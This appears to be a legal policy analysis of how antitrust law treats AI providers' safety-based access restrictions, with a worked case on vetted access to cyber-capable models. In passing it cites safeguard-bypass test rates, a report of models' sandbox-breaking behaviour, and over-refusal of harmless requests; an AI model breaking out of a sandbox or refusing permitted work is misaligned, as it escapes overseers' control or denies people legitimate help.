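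They argue that temporary leadership can do lasting damage, because a provider that leads for only a few months after each release may use that time to extend its advantage into coding tools or legal software, where customers stay longer. Brookings supports the proposal but does not want to bar providers from selling applications, because their skills benefit customers. It doubts that Congress will act, and its own analysis weakens the case for urgency by pointing out that a toolmaker cut off by Anthropic could switch to a GPT or Gemini model of similar quality, or to a cheaper Chinese one. The three large American providers might all shut out the same toolmaker, but that has not happened yet.

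Ramzanali and Rajan believe the rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off. Whether it would have depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic would say that a company about to belong to OpenAI was in a different situation from an independent toolmaker, and the draft does not settle the point. The draft also sets no minimum company size, so a start-up with its first paying customers would have the same duties as OpenAI.

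The safety objection is that providers need to refuse customers on suspicion. Suppose 1,010 organisations apply for a model that could help with dangerous biological research, and 10 of them are dangerous. A screening process that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others will refuse 59 applicants, of whom 50 are harmless. If the provider had to prove that each refused applicant was a threat, it would lose most of the cases, even though it had kept out nearly all the dangerous applicants. A cautious legal department might start admitting doubtful applicants, because rejected applicants can sue and the future victims of a wrongly admitted customer cannot. Publishing detailed grounds for refusal would also help dangerous applicants disguise themselves.

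To address this concern, the proposal would not require a provider to supply companies controlled by foreign adversaries or those on sanctions and national-security lists. The proposal is also meant to include an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but the draft does not quite provide one. It states that nothing in the law shall require a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, that means a provider has no duty to stop misuse, when the intent was evidently to let it refuse the people responsible. Congress could easily correct this, but as drafted, a provider that turned away a suspicious customer would have to argue that its discrimination was reasonable.

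A better rule would judge how a provider screens customers, not whether it was right about each one. The provider would have to apply the same criteria to partners and competitors, give rejected applicants a general reason and a chance to appeal, and let a regulator see the confidential details. It could then refuse customers on suspicion, but would find it hard to refuse a competitor while admitting a partner that posed the same risks. The approved-customer schemes for hacking-capable models already contain some of these elements, though the providers still decide for themselves whether they have applied the schemes fairly.

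## When a safety justification succeeds

American courts seldom consider a defendant's safety reasons. According to a count cited in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), they have decided about 90 per cent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at the first step, where the plaintiff has to show harm to competition. If a provider does have to justify its restriction, it has a fair chance with the argument that the restriction makes its own service safer, but an American court will reject the argument that competition makes the AI industry dangerous, however good the evidence.

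### Competition as the danger

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to quote a price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held the rule unlawful, although the trial judge had not decided whether this was true. The Court said that no such finding was needed, because the argument was "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition improves the quality and safety of goods as well as their price, so an industry that wants an exception must ask Congress for it. An exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute, because cars, drugs and food can all hurt people.

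The same reasoning would defeat a provider that defended its ban on competing models by arguing that the world is safer with fewer frontier developers. Developers racing each other may well test less thoroughly, but a judge could accept that and still rule against the provider.

The Court applied the rule to health care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, which used them to control costs. The Court rejected the dentists' argument that patients would otherwise make dangerous choices about treatment. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the body that runs most American college sport sought lenient treatment for its limits on what colleges could give athletes, arguing that amateurism served higher education. The Court again said that only Congress could grant such an exemption. But the courts considered the NCAA's other argument, that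 many fans prefer amateur sport, because this preference could make college games a distinct product. The trial court accepted that argument for the limits on pay unrelated to education, but not for those on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships.

*Professional Engineers* leaves more room for a firm that acts alone. The Court accepted that a single engineer might refuse to discuss prices before understanding the job, and said antitrust law does not target such individual decisions. In a footnote, it added that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety. These restraints had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. The Court cited a 1970 case in which Wella, a maker of hair products, stopped a wholesaler from selling salon products to the public. The footnote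 helps firms less than it appears to, since a restraint with no anticompetitive effect hardly needs a defence.

### Dangerous nails and milk cartons

Europe's best-known safety defence came from Hilti, which made guns that fire nails into concrete and steel, and the cartridges that power them. Two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti tried to keep the two firms out of the market, partly by refusing to supply cartridges to dealers that might pass them on to either firm. It defended this by saying that the rival nails were substandard and dangerous.

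The EU's General Court rejected this defence in *Hilti* (1991) without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. The UK had laws against dangerous products and misleading advertising, and authorities to enforce them. According to BAILII's summary of the judgment, a dominant firm that can use such procedures may not try to eliminate the products itself. Quimbee's *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti* notes that Hilti had not warned its customers, written to Eurofix-Bauco or reported its concerns to a regulator. A milder solution was also available. The European Commission's original decision (1987) records that Eurofix and Bauco's licences for Hilti's cartridge strips required reasonable precautions to make the strips safe in Hilti's tools.

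Tetra Pak had more than 90 per cent of the market for machines that fill sterile cartons, and it required buyers to use only its own cartons. In *Tetra Pak II* (1994), it defended this requirement on grounds of technical needs, product liability and public health. According to the headnote on BAILII, none of these justified the obstacles it had created for competing products. The General Court pointed out that Tetra Pak could have told customers what specifications a carton had to meet.

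In both cases, a dominant firm was policing other firms' products. A provider that blocks requests for malware, by contrast, is controlling its own product. Forbidding deployers to train rival models because those models might lack safeguards is much closer to Hilti. The provider is then excluding products that do not exist yet, on the assumption that they will be unsafe, although the EU's AI Act already regulates such models.

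The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (September 2026), which do not bind the courts, keep both precedents and add that it is not generally a dominant firm's task to make others obey the law. They also accept product safety and network safety as possible justifications. The aim must be "genuine and objectively defined", which it can be if it comes from legislation, soft law or an impartial standards process. Many rules in acceptable-use policies come only from the provider's judgement, so this condition could be hard to meet.

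### Two app stores

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of app distribution and their commissions of up to 30 per cent on in-app purchases. Epic lost its federal antitrust claims against Apple but won those against Google.

Apple let iPhone users install apps only through its own store, where staff reviewed them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that this harmed competition but accepted that it also made iPhones more secure and private, and therefore more attractive to buyers. In surveys, 50 to 62 per cent of iPhone users said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy one, and Epic's chief executive had bought an iPhone partly for that reason. Epic objected that these were social benefits of the kind *Professional Engineers* had excluded. The court replied that Apple had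 not agreed with Google to stop competing, and that buyers could choose between Apple's closed system and Google's more open one.

Epic then had to prove that a substantially less restrictive system would be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more. It proposed the system used on Apple's Mac computers, where users can install software from anywhere and Apple scans it for malware if the developer asks. No person reviews the software as part of that scan. A human reviewer might notice that a tic-tac-toe game requests access to health data, and Epic had not shown that software alone would catch such tricks. A version with human review would have been secure enough, but Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for its technology.

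Apple now runs something close to that version in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act has required it to allow other app stores since 2024. Apple combines automated checks with human review and introduced a separate fee for its technology. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence that the alternative works, although Apple maintains that it is less safe. Similarly, if an AI provider relaxes a restriction in one region or on one cloud, that may be the best evidence for deployers challenging the restriction elsewhere.

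In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in distributing Android apps. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (Judge McKeown, 2025). Android users could install apps directly from a website, but only after changing a setting and clicking through up to 14 warning screens. Epic found that 35 per cent of the people who started to install *Fortnite* this way gave up after seeing the warnings. Google showed the same screens for a trusted developer's site as for an obviously malicious one. It also gave 22 leading game developers cash and other benefits in exchange for not launching on rival Android stores, and these deals had no evident connection with security.

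The jury gave no reasons for rejecting Google's justifications, but several differences from Apple's case may explain why it did. Apple's reviewers examined each app, whereas Google's warnings took no account of where an app came from. Apple's system had been closed from the start, while Google had offered an open system and then paid others to stay away from its rivals. Epic also defined the markets differently. Against Google, it proved a market limited to Android apps, and on the monopolisation claim the judge told jurors to consider only benefits to consumers in that market. Google's argument that its rules helped Android compete with the iPhone therefore carried less weight.

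The injunction against Google, which runs until November 2027, shows how a court can end an exclusion while keeping safety checks. Google must carry rival app stores in its own store and let them offer its catalogue of apps. It may take "reasonable measures" to ensure that the rival stores and their apps are secure, sell nothing illegal and meet its content standards, as long as the measures are comparable to its checks on ordinary apps. It may charge a reasonable fee based on its actual costs. A three-person technical committee handles disputes, and in them Google must show that a technical requirement is "strictly necessary" for safety and security.

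MLex's *Google, Epic withdraw bid to modify US Play Store injunction* (2026) reports that in July the two companies dropped their joint request to change these terms, and that Google promised to keep complying. Ars Technica's *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week* (2026) reports that the first rival stores were expected within days. The results should show whether Google's security fears were justified.

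### Signs of pretext

Few firms admit that a stated reason was false, so courts look for signs, such as a reason that appeared only after the dispute began. In *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), a later stage of the photocopier case, Kodak said it had withheld parts from independent repairers to protect its patents. But its parts manager testified that he had not thought about patents when the policy began, and only 65 of the thousands of parts were patented. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the jury would more likely than not have found the patent argument a pretext. In 2000 another federal appeals court declined to look into a patent owner's motives in this way, so American courts disagree about how far to examine them.

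A lack of supporting internal documents can also weaken a safety defence. AstraZeneca withdrew the marketing authorisations for one form of its ulcer drug in several countries, which hindered generic copies. It later said it had done so because of the burden of drug-safety reporting. The European Commission recalls that the General Court found this explanation not credible, because no internal document supported it and AstraZeneca had acted differently in different countries.

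Sometimes a company's internal documents hurt its safety justification more than having no documents would. In April 2025 a judge held Apple in contempt for evading an order to let developers link to outside payment pages. Internal messages showed that staff had chosen the wording of a warning screen because it sounded scary. Apple has taken that dispute to the Supreme Court, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026). A plaintiff suing a model provider would look for similar messages about refusals and warnings.

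Exceptions can also show that a justification is weak. In 1992 the Supreme Court doubted Kodak's claim that it excluded independent repairers to protect its reputation for quality, because Kodak let customers repair their own machines, and those customers were just as likely to blame Kodak for a bad repair. In *Android Auto*, Google's exception for one outside app raised similar doubts about its justification. An AI provider might require deployers' coding agents to get human approval before running a command, but let its own agent run commands unattended. It may have a good explanation, perhaps that it can monitor its own agent more closely, but it will need evidence of this.

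Uneven enforcement is easier to measure. Suppose 200 deployers break the same rule, and 20 of them compete with the provider. The provider suspends 12 of those 20 and 18 of the other 180, so its competitors are six times as likely to lose access. The competitors' breaches may have been more serious, but a provider without records of each case could not show that.

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) shows how specific a technical explanation has to be. Microsoft mixed the code of its browser, Internet Explorer, with that of Windows, and left the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. It defended both practices with general claims about the benefits of integration, and lost. Microsoft won on a third practice, in which Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser. It explained that certain functions, such as Windows Help, needed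 features that the rival browser Navigator lacked, and the government did not rebut this.

A safety reason can be genuine even if the firm gains commercially, since a firm can profit from being trusted. Courts can also accept part of a justification. In *Epic v. Apple*, the trial judge agreed that Apple deserved some payment for its technology but not that this explained the 30 per cent rate. This helps the plaintiff at the next stage, because a proposed alternative then has to achieve only the part of the aim that the court accepted.

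### Necessity, and who has to prove it

A sincere safety reason can still fail if the restriction does more harm to competition than it needs to. The side that has to prove this differs:

| Rules | Who must prove it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of reason | Plaintiff | An alternative is virtually as effective and costs little more |
| EU Article 102 | Dominant firm | No less restrictive means would achieve the aim |
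| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated platform | The measure is strictly necessary and proportionate |
| Injunction against Google | Google | The technical requirement is strictly necessary for safety and security |

Epic's failure to explain how Apple would be paid shows how much the burden of proof matters. Under Article 102, Apple would have had to show that no workable payment system existed. The European Commission puts the burden on the dominant firm because the firm knows best why it acted and is well placed to prove it. The firm cannot rely on "vague, general and theoretical claims". But when the Commission assesses efficiencies, it considers only alternatives that are realistic for the firm's business, so a rival cannot defeat the defence by pointing to a hypothetical perfect filter.

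Under the Digital Markets Act, the measures that phone platforms take to protect their systems from outside apps must be "strictly necessary and proportionate". The Act covers only listed services, and AI models as such are not on the list. A court applying Article 102 could still draw on this standard, since the Article 102 test is already close to it. In the UK, a firm with strategic market status that breaches a conduct requirement can plead an exemption for countervailing benefits. It must show that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and that no less harmful conduct would produce them.

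For model access, the usual alternatives to a ban are identity checks, monitoring and audits. Suppose customers would attempt a certain misuse 100 times a year, and a ban on a whole field of work would prevent every attempt. Identity checks stop 80 attempts and monitoring catches half of the rest, so 10 succeed. If each success is a $10,000 fraud, these measures leave losses of $100,000 a year, and a court would probably prefer them to a ban that shuts out hundreds of honest firms. But if a single success could start an epidemic, stopping 90 per cent of attempts is not virtually as effective as stopping them all.

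The calculation also depends on whether people could get the same help elsewhere. If 95 of the 100 people could get it from an open model, the ban prevents only five successful attempts. The alternative stops 90 per cent of those, leaving an average of half a success a year. A provider that ignores what other models can do will therefore overstate the benefit of its own restriction. A restriction that was necessary when only one model had a dangerous ability may also become unnecessary a few months later, as other models gain it.

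### What legal duties add

A restriction is easier to defend if the law encourages it. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must give deployers that build on a model certain information, including its acceptable-use policy, though some open models are exempt. Providers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

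The duty to disclose an acceptable-use policy gives a provider little help in defending what the policy contains, because a provider could meet that duty by disclosing a very permissive policy. The Act's code of practice is more useful. It is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its examples of safety measures include filtering requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users before opening it to more people. Since the code is soft law, a vetting scheme based on it should have an objectively defined aim. The provider must still show that it needed to exclude the customers it turned away.

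California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. If a published framework requires a restriction, a provider can truthfully say that dropping it without changing the framework would break the law, but a plaintiff will answer that the provider wrote the framework itself.

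The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976). Detroit Edison, an electricity company, gave customers light bulbs at no extra charge, and a shopkeeper who sold bulbs sued. Michigan's regulator had approved the scheme as part of the company's tariff, so the company could not end it without approval. The Court still refused to exempt the scheme from antitrust law, because the company had largely chosen it. The Court has since held that private firms are immune only if the state clearly authorises a restraint and actively supervises it. California does neither for a rule that a developer chooses to put in its framework.

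A provider has a much stronger defence if the law orders it to impose a particular restriction. If sanctions law forbids a provider to supply a named company, the provider has made no choice for competition law to judge. Since *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), EU courts have held that a firm escapes Articles 101 and 102 if legislation requires its conduct or removes all room for competition, but not if legislation merely encourages the conduct. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), a regulator's approval of the company's prices was no defence, because the company could have changed them. In the US, unless a statute expressly displaces antitrust law, federal regulation does so only if the two are clearly incompatible.

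A provider with a duty to reduce risk can choose between filters, vetting, closer monitoring and a later release. If it chose the one that shut out a rival, a court can still ask why. The European Commission says more generally that complying with other legislation does not rule out a breach of Article 102.

### Harm to people outside the market

The most serious harms from a model may fall on people who are not its provider's customers, such as patients at a hospital that loses its records to an attack. A deployer could argue that preventing such harms does not count as a justification in a competition case. *Professional Engineers* supports this argument because it limits the rule of reason to effects on competition. Even benefits to a firm's own customers may not count if they arise in a different market. The Ninth Circuit left that question open in both Epic cases, and Judge McKeown held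 that the trial judge could leave such benefits out of the jury instructions on monopolisation.

A US provider's best reply is that its customers also want other people protected. A bank may not want to build on a model that is notorious for cyberattacks, or that regulators might suddenly withdraw. Apple won with a similar argument, but it had evidence from surveys and sales. A provider would need similar evidence about deployers, many of whom complain more about unnecessary refusals than about lax safeguards. It could add that the restriction reduces its own exposure to lawsuits, a purpose that the footnote in *Professional Engineers* recognises. For plainly criminal uses, it could argue that competition law does not protect sales of malware.

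These replies do not cover every case. Suppose a use is lawful, the risk to strangers is real, customers do not care about that risk and the provider would not be liable. A monopolist that restricts this use and shuts out a rival has no secure defence under American law based on safety alone, even if most people would approve of the restriction. Judges might still accept the defence, probably by taking a generous view of what customers want, but a provider cannot rely on that.

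EU law offers a more direct answer if the provider pleads the right defence. An efficiency defence requires the restriction to benefit the consumers it harms by at least as much as they lose. Benefits outside the market count only if substantially the same people receive them. For example, a restriction might cost deployers and their customers €40 million a year and prevent €500 million of damage from cyberattacks. If this group avoids 5 per cent of the damage, it gains €25 million and the defence fails. The group's share would have to be at least 8 per cent, and the group would also have to overlap substantially with the other people protected.

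Objective necessity has no such overlap requirement, and the European Commission expressly includes public health and safety among its possible aims. A provider worried about harm to third parties should therefore plead necessity. To distinguish *Hilti*, it can argue that it is controlling its own model, that no public authority decides request by request who may use one, and that the police usually act only after an attack. This argument is persuasive for restrictions on malware or help with a toxin, but much less so for restrictions on lawful uses such as political campaigning.

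Some providers may argue that a restriction brings in profits that pay for safety research. Under the Commission's guidelines, the similar claim that higher profits pay for research and development is normally too indirect to count. British law on dominance broadly follows the European approach, but the exemption for firms with strategic market status refers to benefits for users, which leaves less room to justify a restriction on the grounds that it prevents harm to other people.

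### What a provider should have on file

A provider cannot convincingly create most of this evidence after a complaint arrives:

1. A dated risk assessment from before the restriction took effect, naming the harm, its likely victims and how the model could contribute to it.
2. Tests or incident reports on the model concerned, with a comparison of what attackers could already do with open models.
3. A record of who made the decision and why, including any commercial reasons and any part played by sales staff.
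4. A comparison of identity checks, monitoring, audits and other realistic alternatives, with their costs, measured results and the reason for rejecting each.
5. The criteria for access, with a log of every exception, including exceptions for partners, investors' companies and the provider's own products.
6. Enforcement records that show how the provider treated similar breaches by competitors and by other deployers.
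7. Surveys, contract negotiations or sales data that show whether customers value the safeguard.
8. The exact law, code or standard that supports the restriction, and an account of how much choice it left the provider.
9. Copies of any warnings to customers, competitors or regulators about the danger.
10. Dates on which the provider reviewed the restriction, with the evidence it used to keep, relax or end it.

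## A worked assessment of restricted access to a cyber-capable model

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer blocks on work in those fields, and customers must pass Anthropic's vetting to use it. The two versions cost the same. Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic therefore decides which security firms may use the model behind its own competing product.

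### From a closed preview to a vetting scheme

Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It gave access to a group of what Nolan (2026) called "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms", under the name Project Glasswing. The group included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed its position and let participants warn outsiders who might have the same weaknesses.

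On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the preview, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from finding every safeguard insufficient to a general release. Fable 5 passed requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put the average at under 5 per cent of sessions.

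Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that companies that make control systems for physical equipment were frustrated at being left out while hackers backed by Iran were disrupting such systems in the US. The consultancy ABI Research thought it practical to start with the largest vendors but warned that this would add to their market power. In June a US export order shut down most access to the restricted models. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that two early testers, Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders then argued the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, but their complaint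 was against the government.

In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, while Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described its arrival in partners' tools as "coming soon". That gave Anthropic's product a head start. Anthropic now runs a vetting scheme with three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
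|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

For the second tier, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, membership of an industry body or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without any of these can instead show a year's business registration, two certified testers and a redacted example of its work. These criteria are fairly objective, as the *Metro* test for selective distribution requires. At least one firm in a similar business to Claude Security, the code-security vendor Cycode, has announced that it joined the scheme.

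The rules on serving customers matter more to a competing security firm. Approval covers only internal work by default, and the firm must apply again for each service or product it sells. It may have its own staff run the model for customers, or sell a defensive product whose users never direct the model, but it cannot yet sell one whose users can prompt the model. This limit does not obviously favour Anthropic, because Claude Security's customers also receive results rather than access to the model, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted. But a rival must tell Anthropic what its product does, who uses it and how, and Anthropic's product team would like to have that information. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, but the scheme's rules provide no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

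OpenAI's scheme is stricter about products, which it leaves to a separate partner programme. In a June 2026 version of *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI told approved firms to keep their security work in an account that served no customers. The contract addendum in OpenAI's application form makes most customers cover third-party claims arising from misuse of their access, with no cap on liability. A large security company can insure against that risk more easily than a start-up can.

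### The danger, and the time a restriction buys

The danger is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had stronger security than previous ones, and AISI had not planted a way in. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the results show what an attacker might do with an unrestricted version rather than what a member of the public can do today.

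A second evaluation, which the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Restricting the best closed models delays attackers only until open models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's figure, an applicant refused access in December 2026 would have to wait until about June or July 2027 for an open model that matches today's best capability.

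Defenders can fix a great many weaknesses in half a year, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding that the argument over access no longer matters. But defenders need people to do this work. Anthropic itself said that once its models had found weaknesses, the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching them. A restriction that shuts out capable security firms may therefore waste part of the time it gives defenders.

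### The hypothetical case

The provider in this example is invented, and its numbers do not describe Anthropic or OpenAI. It has 45 per cent of the relevant market, defined here as supplying businesses with models that have advanced cyber abilities. It also sells a security product built on its best model. It offers a less restricted version of that model to approved organisations and judges applicants on their general trustworthiness, without publishing detailed criteria.

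The provider refuses 30 of the 60 rival security firms that apply (50 per cent) and 10 of the 340 other applicants (about 3 per cent), so a rival is 17 times as likely to be refused. If the provider had chosen the 40 refusals at random from all 400 applicants, about 6 would have been rivals, and a random selection would almost never include as many as 30.

So the provider, or something about its criteria, is treating rivals differently. The gap alone does not show that safety was a pretext, because rivals may have asked for more dangerous abilities. Suppose the applications divide like this:

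| What the applicant wanted | Rivals refused | Others refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for test attacks | 30 of 45 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Help with defence only | 0 of 15 | 0 of 325 |
| All applications | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 340 (3%) |

Within each row, rivals and others now fare the same. The overall gap exists only because three-quarters of the rivals wanted attack tools and few of the others did.

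A breakdown that looks fair can also hide discrimination. If the provider classed ordinary code scanning as an attack tool because rivals sell it, comparing firms within that class would conceal the discrimination. A court would therefore want to know when the provider drew up its categories and whether its sales staff were involved. Pairs of similar applicants would be better evidence than any of these rates. If the provider refused a rival but admitted a bank with the same accreditation, security controls and planned use, it would need to explain why.

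The refusal rates also don't measure harm to competition, which depends on what the 30 firms can do instead. Say two other providers sell comparable models and each also refuses half of the rivals. If the three decide independently, the proportion of rivals with no supplier is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or between seven and eight of the 60. If all three use much the same criteria and turn away the same firms, 30 have no supplier. Even then, competition may survive if the 30 are small and the admitted rivals include the strongest.

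### The case in American law

The refused firms would probably lose. A 45 per cent share is well below the level at which American courts usually find monopoly power, and slightly below what they usually require for attempted monopolization. The firms might instead allege that the provider is trying to monopolize security software. Showing that it gained an advantage in that market would not be enough, because the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that a plaintiff must show a dangerous probability of monopoly in the second market too. A provider with a new security product and 60 competitors is unlikely to be close to a monopoly.

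The refusal itself is also hard to challenge, because these applicants never had the restricted version, so they cannot point to a profitable relationship that the provider gave up. Not all enforcers accept defendants' broad reading of the precedents. In a speech as a deputy assistant attorney general, Kades rejected the idea that *Trinko* virtually immunises refusals to deal. His view might encourage the Justice Department to bring a case on better facts, but monopoly power would still be missing here.

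Section 1 requires an agreement, and a refused applicant has not made one with the provider. The claim would be much more serious if the provider had settled its access list with another lab, because competitors would then have agreed on whom to supply.

A court is therefore unlikely to reach the safety justification. If it did, the provider could argue that it was controlling its own model and that many customers don't want to buy from a company whose product is helping criminals. The 50 and 3 per cent rates would help the refused firms persuade a jury that this was a pretext. The firms would still have to propose an alternative that was virtually as effective, such as admitting them to a defensive tier or giving them the model's results without access to the model. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said the risk falls sharply when users receive specific outputs such as a patch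 or an alert, which supports the second option. Receiving only outputs would satisfy a firm that sells code scanning but would be of little use to one whose customers pay it to break into their networks.

### The case in European law

A 45 per cent share does not create a presumption of dominance in the EU, but it is high enough for a finding if the next provider is much smaller and customers have no good alternative. The provider would argue that open models are an alternative, which is in some tension with its safety defence. If an open model six months behind is good enough for a security firm, it is probably also good enough for many attackers, so refusing the firm achieves less. The provider can hold both positions only by arguing that six months is a short wait for a business but valuable time for people repairing software. That argument is reasonable for a restriction that lasts six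 months, but each new model would restart the wait and leave refused firms permanently behind.

If the provider is dominant, the refused firms have a strong case that it abused its dominance. The provider has opened the model to 360 outside organisations, including 30 rivals, so it can hardly present the model as a facility built for its own use. *Android Auto* would then apply, and the firms would not have to prove that access was indispensable. The law firm Linklaters points to a second route through *Google Shopping*, where the Court of Justice held that the strict *Bronner* conditions do not cover a dominant firm that grants access on discriminatory terms to favour its own service. Stylianou (2026) suggests in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto* that the Court "may have moved too far too fast", but for now a national authority has to follow the European rule.

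The authority must show that the refusals could harm competition in security software. Evidence that corporate buyers insist on tools built on the newest models would strongly support this. The provider must then justify its decisions, and the 50 per cent refusal rate matters much more here than in America because the provider has to explain it. The provider needs a record for each of the 30 firms that shows which risk it identified and how it treated non-rivals with the same risk, because citing "general trustworthiness" will not be enough.

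The provider also has to show that nothing milder would have worked. Both real schemes make a flat refusal harder to defend. Anthropic gives an applicant for a higher tier the lower tier if the applicant qualifies for it, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky instead of cutting them all off. Filters are improving too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks in those tests gave no protection. But a filter that lets through 8.5 per cent of hostile attempts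 is not enough for the most dangerous abilities, and the provider could fairly refuse those to a firm with no accreditation or poor security.

On these facts, if the provider is dominant, it could probably defend refusing attack tools to poorly qualified firms under EU law. But it would probably lose against rivals that wanted only defensive help or were comparable to applicants it had admitted. A British court could reach the same result, though it would be freer to insist on the *Bronner* conditions.

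### Changing one fact at a time

A provider with a 15 per cent market share wins in both systems. It would win even if it had refused all 60 rivals to protect its own product, because they could buy from the suppliers with the other 85 per cent. A lawyer should still check which market the 15 per cent describes. A provider with 15 per cent of all model sales might supply nearly every model with this level of cyber ability, and 15 per cent would then be the wrong figure to use.

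Publishing the access criteria and allowing an outside appeal would barely change the American result, because the refused firms' claims already fail on market power. In Europe, these steps could decide the case. Suppose an independent reviewer examines the 30 refusals and upholds 27. The refusal rate for rivals falls only to 45 per cent, but the provider now has a credible explanation for nearly all the refusals. If the reviewer instead overturns 24, the rate falls to 10 per cent. The appeal would then undo most of the harm, though a rival that lost a year's contracts while waiting may still have a claim. Publishing the criteria helps less if they are biased. For example, a rule against supplying anyone who sells security software would be clear but would exclude every rival.

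**The provider exempts its own product.** Suppose the provider's security customers can prompt the unrestricted model without identity checks, while rivals and their customers cannot. An attacker who failed the vetting could subscribe to the provider's product instead, so the restriction would do little to protect the public. An American jury might well see the safety rationale as a pretext, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove monopoly power and overcome the provider's freedom to refuse to deal. In Europe, a dominant provider would almost certainly lose. It might then comply by applying the same checks to its own customers, which would end the discrimination but still leave rivals without access.

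Anthropic favoured its own product, Claude Security, in a much milder way in August. The product got Mythos 5 before partners' tools did, but its customers still received only the results. The time needed to test a new arrangement with outsiders could explain a lead of a few weeks, but a lead of several months after every release would be harder to explain on safety grounds.

If a government ordered the provider to refuse named firms, the order would give the provider a strong defence in that country. An informal request leaves the decision with the provider. It is good evidence that someone other than the provider's commercial staff saw a danger, but it does not by itself make the refusals lawful in either system. A European authority would also want to know why a request from the US government justified excluding European firms.

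The request would also have to cover the rivals the provider refused. If officials named only 20 of the 30 refused rivals, the provider would still have to explain why it turned away 10 of the remaining 40 rivals, or 25 per cent, when it refused only 3 per cent of everyone else. If the officials had taken the 20 names from a list the provider gave them, the request would add very little to its defence.

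## Which forms of safety cooperation between labs are lawful

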